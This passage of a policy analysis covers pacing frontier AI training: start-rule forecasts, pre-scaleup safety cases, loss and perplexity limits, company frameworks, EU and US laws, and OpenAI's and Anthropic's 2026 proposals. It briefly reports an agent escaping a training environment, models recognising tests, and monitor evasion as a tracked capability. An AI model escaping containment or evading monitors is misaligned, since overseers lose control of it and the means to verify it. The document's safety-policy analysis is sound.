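A developer that can't speed up a safeguard can slow down the model. Solving the start rule for growth gives the fastest pace that still leaves enough time, where $x$ is the current score:

$$g \leq \frac{H - x - z\sigma}{T} = \frac{195 - 174 - 6.56}{0.75} \approx 19 \text{ points a year}$$

A developer whose models improve by 28 points a year would have to slow that pace by about a third until the safeguard was ready. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something close to this in September 2026, when he suggested pacing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. Two months later he disclosed a training delay at the company (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

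METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the leaders, requires a company to write a "pre-scaleup safety case" before it scales up its leading model. This is an argument, based on test results, scaling laws and transcripts of the model's behaviour, that the next round of training won't take the model past a threshold before the required safeguards are in place. A third party must approve the case, and training may go only as far as the approved case allows. The company repeats its full evaluation when a model's *effective compute*, which counts better training methods as extra compute, reaches four times that of the last model evaluated. It also repeats the evaluation at least every six months, to catch improvements made after pretraining.

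The factor of four is sensible because published methods have predicted scores that far ahead with tolerable errors. METR warns that the template's stricter measures may be inadequate for the most advanced developers, who can't compare their model with a stronger one that others have already tested.

Pachocki proposes a limit on pretraining loss instead. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One advantage of setting this requirement before a run is that developers forecast loss better than other quantities. A loss limit also accounts for improvements in the training recipe, which a compute limit would miss.

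凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan considers loss useful for forecasting but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. First, loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, developers could change their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model, with almost no downside. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

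Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of the second problem: a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, however capable it is. Larsen et al. think auditors could catch obvious tricks by reading the training code and data, but that it may be unclear whether some changes, such as a new training objective, count as tricks. They also worry about an *overhang*, in which researchers keep finding better methods while the limit holds and a company could use them all at once when it ends. In the start rule, $g$ would then jump just as the limit was lifted. They still favour the proposal, ideally with a limit on unused methods as well.

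Ivanov estimates that capping loss could at most halve the pace of progress, if the results for open-weight models also hold for the leading companies' models. Halving 28 points a year gives 14, below the 19 the example allows. But one new post-training method could add the other 5 points, as o1 showed, so a limit on loss needs a second limit that applies after pretraining.

### Revising the first assessment

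Aircraft engineers expect to revise their first hazard assessment. Under SAE's guideline, they follow the functional hazard assessment with a preliminary assessment of the proposed systems, which they update as the design develops, and then a final assessment of the aircraft as built. In the braking example, suppose the designers choose computer-controlled brakes. A power failure can now disable the brakes, so the engineers have to give the power supply a share of the permitted failure rate. If the same supply also runs the thrust reversers, one fault could remove two ways of stopping, so the engineers go back and add that combination to the aircraft-level assessment.

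The target for a catastrophic failure stays at one in a billion per flight hour throughout, even if a part such as a brake fails too often. Engineers can change how they divide the target among the parts, and they can reclassify a failure if they have evidence that its effect is less severe than they thought, but they have to persuade the regulator.

A developer could treat its first assessment the same way, updating the forecast after each trial model and again after pretraining. New evidence might also justify moving the threshold, for example if a laboratory trial shows that novices gain little from a model that scores 195. But the tolerable level of harm shouldn't be raised just because a model has exceeded it.

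Critics object that frontier developers have no equivalent of the aviation regulator to persuade, so they will bend revisable requirements to fit the model they have. They can point to Anthropic, which committed in 2023 to defining the level above ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, shortly before the release of Opus 4, did not publicly define that level. By July 2026, the company was on version 3.4. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the rewritten policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since the company can change the plans it contains.

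An innocent explanation for at least some of these changes is that the early thresholds were too vague to apply. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it learned something or because the rule was inconvenient, since it would publish a new version with reasons in either case. METR's template requires a committee to approve each change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and requires the company to publish the change with a log and links to earlier versions. These requirements let outsiders see when a company loosens its rules, but don't prevent it from doing so.

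### Registering forecasts in advance

A developer can make it harder to adjust a requirement to suit the test result by registering its forecast before the training run, with a date and a range, along with the threshold, the safeguard and the conditions for changing either. If the model then scores 197 and the developer announces that the threshold should have been 200, everyone can see that the threshold changed and when. The developer may still be right about the new threshold, but a reasonable rule would be to apply a looser threshold only from the next model onwards, unless the evidence for it predates the test result.

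Registering a forecast also lets people score the forecaster. Apollo Research published its forecasts of agent benchmarks in February 2025, so a year later people could see that its forecast for basic agents had been 20 points too low. OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 was less useful for this, since the company registered it only internally and published it with the result.

Upper bounds are easy to check. If a well-calibrated developer registers twenty independent 95% upper bounds, models should exceed one of them on average. They would exceed three or more about 8% of the time, and four or more less than 2% of the time. Four or more misses would be good evidence that the developer's ranges are too narrow, and the size of the misses would help it choose a larger $\sigma$ for the next run.

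A forecaster could avoid misses by registering very high bounds, so the score has to penalise caution as well. One option is a logarithmic score, where a developer states a probability $p$ that the model will cross the threshold and receives a penalty of $-\ln p$ if it crosses and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't. In the opening example, a developer that trusted the slow growth rate would give a 0.4% chance of crossing within nine months, and one that trusted the fast rate would give 50%. If models cross, the first developer's penalty is about 5.4 and the second's is 0.7. If they don't, the first developer's penalty is almost zero and the second's is again 0.7. A developer minimises its expected penalty by reporting the probability it believes.

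Judging a forecaster's record takes many independent forecasts, which are hard to collect. A developer may carry out only a few large runs a year, and the errors in twenty benchmark forecasts for one model tend to be correlated. A good record is also weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate for the first run that uses a new training method. Scoring will reveal a careless forecaster within a few years, but it can't show that the forecast for next month's run is right.

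Developers also have commercial reasons to keep forecasts private. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's past losses showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, and a forecast for a planned run would reveal more. The developer could instead deposit the forecast with an outside auditor and publish it after release. METR's template already has companies share their scaling laws, or their estimates of when they will cross a threshold, with an auditor every three to six months. The auditor would need to receive each forecast before the run starts and keep the original.

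## What companies and laws require before a training run

METR's template would require a company to share its forecasts with an auditor and get approval before each large increase in training. None of the frameworks and laws below requires as much. This section compares whether each one requires the developer, before the run starts, to have a capability forecast, a threshold, a safeguard in place and a rule for when not to start.

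### What companies have promised

The broadest promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

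Assessing a model's risks before training it requires some kind of forecast, although the commitments don't mention one. The commitments are voluntary, and the words "as appropriate" let each company decide whether to assess risks that early.

Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025. METR identified nine common elements in them, such as thresholds, security and the timing of tests. None of the nine is a forecast for a planned model. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, and eight contain conditions for halting development. The halting conditions mostly depend on test results, so they can interrupt a run or prevent the next one, but they help little in deciding whether to start a run that will go well beyond any existing model.

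The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it, and OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be. These requirements are strict, but they apply only after OpenAI has trained a model far enough to discover that it is dangerous.

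Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0, sets alert thresholds below its "critical capability levels". The company aims to test often enough to get a warning before a model reaches a critical level, and it may pause further development if it lacks adequate safeguards. An alert threshold serves the same purpose as the start point $S$ in the last section. Google DeepMind can also lower the threshold or test more often if progress speeds up. Among the three leading companies' rules, this comes closest to including a growth rate.

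Some thresholds are easier to set in advance than others. OpenAI's "High" level for biology compares the help a novice gets from the model with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't change as other models improve. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. That depends partly on what rivals have released by the time training ends, so Meta would have to forecast their models as well as its own. METR notes that xAI and Magic, which develops coding models, rely heavily on benchmark scores. A developer can compare a score threshold directly with a forecast, although a score is a weak guide to the hazard.

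### Anthropic's pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy prohibited starting some training runs. If one of Anthropic's models needed stronger security than the company could provide, it would not train another model of equal or greater capability. It would also monitor models during pretraining and pause if one became as capable as the model that needed stronger security. Anthropic could decide whether to start a run without a precise forecast, because it needed to know only whether the planned model would be at least as capable as the earlier one.

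Version 3 of the policy dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers end up setting the pace. That argument is serious, and it would apply to any developer acting alone. TIME reported that the company kept a narrower promise, to delay development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. But that promise depends on two judgments by the people who would lose from a delay, and outsiders could hardly show that either was wrong.

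Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a run anyway. Dario Amodei announced that pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, because the company's next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision.

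This is the clearest public case of a frontier developer holding back a run until its safeguards improve. Anthropic set the requirement before the model existed and chose to improve the security of the weights, which can't protect a copy that has already been stolen. Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is only enough time to change software and working practices, not to build protection against the most capable states. The announcement also includes no measure of the higher standard, so outsiders can't check in January whether Anthropic has met it.

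OpenAI has also stopped work, but in response to an incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. The same month, the company applied a standard for release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had already trained.

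### The European Union's duty to notify

The EU's AI Act has the earliest trigger of the laws considered here. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains that companies can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold, because training takes a lot of planning and they allocate their computing power in advance.

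Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run will take about 145 days and pass the threshold on day 29:

$$\frac{10^{25}}{10{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 29 \text{ days}$$

As soon as the developer approves the plan, it knows the model will pass the threshold. If it approves the plan a month before the run, its notice is due before training starts. If training starts on the day of approval, the notice is due by day 14, two weeks before the model passes the threshold.

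This legal duty is based on a forecast of compute alone, which a developer can calculate to within a few per cent. The forecast gives the Commission little idea of what the model will be able to do. The developer may also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

The Act's more demanding duties are to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks and protect it against theft. It is unclear how much these duties bind a company before release, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that an unreleased model falls outside the Act. The Commission could reply that Article 52 would then make little sense, since it provides for notice of models that are still in training.

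The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI adds detail to the AI Act's requirements. It is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Of the instruments in this section, only the Code's safety chapter explicitly requires a capability forecast. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories must justify it and describe its assumptions and uncertainties.

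Signatories also agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. That judgment must include a safety margin for things like improvements made after the assessment, weak elicitation and safeguards that users might get around. The safety margin is the same idea as $z\sigma$ in the start rule, except that signatories choose its size themselves.

A developer can easily meet the forecasting duty with a poor forecast. A range as wide as "between 2027 and 2035" for reaching the next tier is enough, and the Code does not require the developer to score the estimate afterwards. The forecast also concerns a date rather than a particular training run, so it is more useful for planning a secure data centre than for deciding whether to start training next month.

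The deadline is also lenient. A new signatory has four weeks after notifying the Commission to confirm its safety framework. In the example, a developer that started on the day of approval and used all the time available would confirm its framework on day 42. By then the run would have used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 50% more than the threshold.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts training a model and intends to use that much compute, so the law can apply before the run ends. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they protect unreleased weights and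 how they manage risks from using models internally.

The law doesn't require a forecast or set the thresholds or the level of security. Its more specific duties come later. The company must review its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, and it must publish a report on the model by the time of release.

SB 53 requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company promised not to start a training run without a certain safeguard and then did so anyway, California could fine it. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason not to write strict frameworks. A company can also remove a promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change.

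New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and works in much the same way. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The legislature's original version banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban, which would have applied only at release. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor with regular access would be well placed to keep any forecasts the developer registered.

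California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down fully. A developer can prepare all of these without knowing what the model will be able to do. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

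Sam McCandlish's December 2026 disclosure about Anthropic's compute supports that objection, because some Claude models that advanced the frontier were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes post-training. A commenter there suggests that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations can therefore miss some of the world's most capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider a model's capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research. Lowering the threshold will help for a while, but it would have to keep falling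 as training methods improve.

### US federal arrangements

The federal arrangements of 2026 apply to finished models, and the government has no stated test for whether a company may start training one. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

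President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required companies to report planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations and describe how they would protect those runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Amodei now wants Congress to go further than either order. Ortutay reports that he proposed "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. A regulator can block deployment based on a test, but to block training before it starts, it would need a forecast it trusts enough to override the company's commercial reasons to proceed. Otherwise, it would have to test checkpoints and stop the run partway through.

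The table shows what each arrangement requires before a run begins.

| Arrangement | Forecast | Threshold | Safeguard in place | Rule for not starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Implied, "as appropriate" | Yes, each company sets its own | No | Only in the extreme case |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | None for a particular run | Yes | Stronger security, if an existing model needs it | Yes |
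| Anthropic, since February 2026 | None for a particular run | Yes | At the company's discretion | No unilateral commitment |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | No | Yes | Only if tests have shown a need | Only after a model reaches "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | No | Yes | Only if tests have shown a need | A possible hold after an alert |
| EU AI Act | Compute only | 10²⁵ operations | Unclear before release | No |
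| EU Code of Practice | Date of reaching the next risk tier | Yes | Security suited to current models | Yes, if the developer judges the risk unacceptable |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | In the company's own framework | Whatever the framework promises | No |
| US federal, 2026 | No | None published | No | No |

### OpenAI's "common limits" proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a requirement that would apply before a model exists. Jakub Pachocki argued for it in the 22 November essay in which the company released its loss figures. He starts from the idea that a language model is a compressor, because the better it predicts text, the less information is needed to store that text. He thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from this process, and that developers' other techniques mainly harness it.

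*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki writes that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly from better compression, so a measure based on perplexity could track general intelligence even if AI systems do most of the model development. He adds that developers may not yet be testing for the capabilities he expects at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects today's alignment checks to get worse, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested.

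He concludes that developers should agree on how to evaluate such models and challenge one another's safety arguments by the time anyone first uses the models, often well before release. He also concludes that they should adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. Developers would set later limits in the same way.

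Pachocki's essay doesn't set the first limit or a starting date, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Larsen and colleagues list four other problems, which Pachocki acknowledges. Losses are hard to compare between companies, and they don't correspond to evaluations that a developer could act on. They also leave out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go.

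Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman made the idea company policy on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin, they want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and want developers to show they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

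Constantin notes that their essay names no first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. They argue that companies must all follow the same rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. Stanciuc recalls that Altman earlier said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. The two positions are compatible only if OpenAI would keep to its own limit while waiting for an agreement, which the proposal doesn't commit it to do.

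According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Altman has suggested a discussion of perplexity as one route to an agreement. He wrote that the leading companies had already agreed, under a White House accord, to establish safety standards, and that such a discussion could further that goal.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but objected that a limit on loss would not account for reinforcement learning, and would encourage developers to game the limit and train in riskier ways.

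Each objection concerns a different term in Fowler's formula for what a safety function achieves. The first is about $\delta R_{max}$, the risk reduction from a function that never fails. Even if every developer obeyed a loss limit, reinforcement learning could make models more dangerous, perhaps faster than Ivanov's estimate suggests. Larsen and colleagues think it is plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could find ways to build smarter systems despite the limit.

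Gaming increases $\delta R_{l}$ because the limit fails to stop a model it should have stopped. Larsen and colleagues suggest auditors could give a suspicious model a short extra round of training to see whether hidden abilities appear. Davidmanheim thinks a pretrained model's loss is still harder to game than most alternatives. That seems right when the alternative is a company's written argument that its model is safe, because an auditor can at least remeasure the loss.

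For a safety engineer, the most important drawback of a limit is that it pushes developers towards reinforcement learning, which increases $\delta R_{c}$, the new risk that the limit creates. A limit could produce models that are less capable but also less trustworthy. The size of this effect is unknown, and developers are already expanding reinforcement learning even without a limit.

Kaplan would therefore track other measures besides loss, such as a model's ability to evade monitoring. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that he would combine these measures with Amodei's proposal that a company wait before using a new model to develop stronger ones. Anthropic has set its waiting period at 14 days, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). A waiting period needs no forecast, because it starts when training ends.

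### The tokenizer objection

Davidmanheim raised a more technical problem on the day Pachocki's essay appeared. Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so its models have a lower loss per token and would look closer to any fixed limit on that loss.

Comparing the companies' published losses directly could be very misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's measure. A rule against losses below 0.70 per token would have banned it while allowing every model on OpenAI's chart, including much stronger ones from 2026. The companies also use different test texts, so tokenizers probably explain only part of the gap.

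Several OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers wasn't hard. They are right that the adjustment is easy, since measuring loss per character removes the problem. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test for all the leading companies. Davidmanheim's complaint is partly that a company proposing a common rule should show good faith by making it fair to its rivals from the start, without waiting for them to point out the problem.

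### A loss limit as a safety requirement

Before a run, a developer can estimate how likely it is to cross a loss limit, without using benchmark scores or judgments about attackers. If the limit is 0.70 and the developer forecasts a loss of 0.71, with a typical error of 0.01, there is about a 16% chance that the loss will fall below the limit. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would have to shrink the run until the forecast was about 0.716.

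The developer can also measure loss throughout the run, which makes a bad forecast much less dangerous. If the loss is falling faster than expected, engineers can stop before it reaches 0.70. They would waste some computing time, but they wouldn't have to discover a new hazard before deciding to stop. Developers can monitor few hazardous capabilities this way, because testing for them takes longer and may require training the model to use tools first.

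The weakness of a loss limit is that it isn't clearly tied to a specific hazard. The reactor's engineers could trace their requirement to a burst vessel, but nobody can explain in the same way why the limit should be 0.70 and not 0.72. Larsen and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, since they think alignment, security and society's preparations are already inadequate and that AI progress should slow down now. Almost any limit near the current frontier would do for someone who agrees, but someone who disagrees has been given no specific danger to weigh against the disadvantages of stopping.

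The safeguard is also undefined. Engineers can estimate how long a secure building will take, but a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring depends on research that could take six months or never succeed. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that researchers will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Developers would face great pressure to say they had reached the milestone, so they would need to agree on a test for it before anyone came near the limit. The test might require a monitor to catch a stated share of planted misbehaviour, including misbehaviour by models that know they may be watched.

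Stein-Perlman would rather limit AI research than the models that companies train. Like Larsen and colleagues, he worries about unused methods accumulating under a loss limit, and he adds that a rival state could steal them. He prefers caps on computing power, followed by delays before companies can use new models. Lorica (2026) likewise argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that people should pay as much attention to AI's share of development work, and to whether monitoring is improving, as to the usual measures of performance.

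Adding Kaplan's other measures would cover more of these dangers, but it would weaken the advantage of setting the limit in advance. Forecasts of a finished model's overall capability can fail when post-training changes, and no published method predicts how well a planned model will evade monitoring. A workable agreement could use the loss forecast to decide whether a run may begin, and apply the other limits to checkpoints before each round of reinforcement learning. Developers would then have to agree in advance to stop a run if a checkpoint exceeded those limits, even though they had already spent heavily on it.
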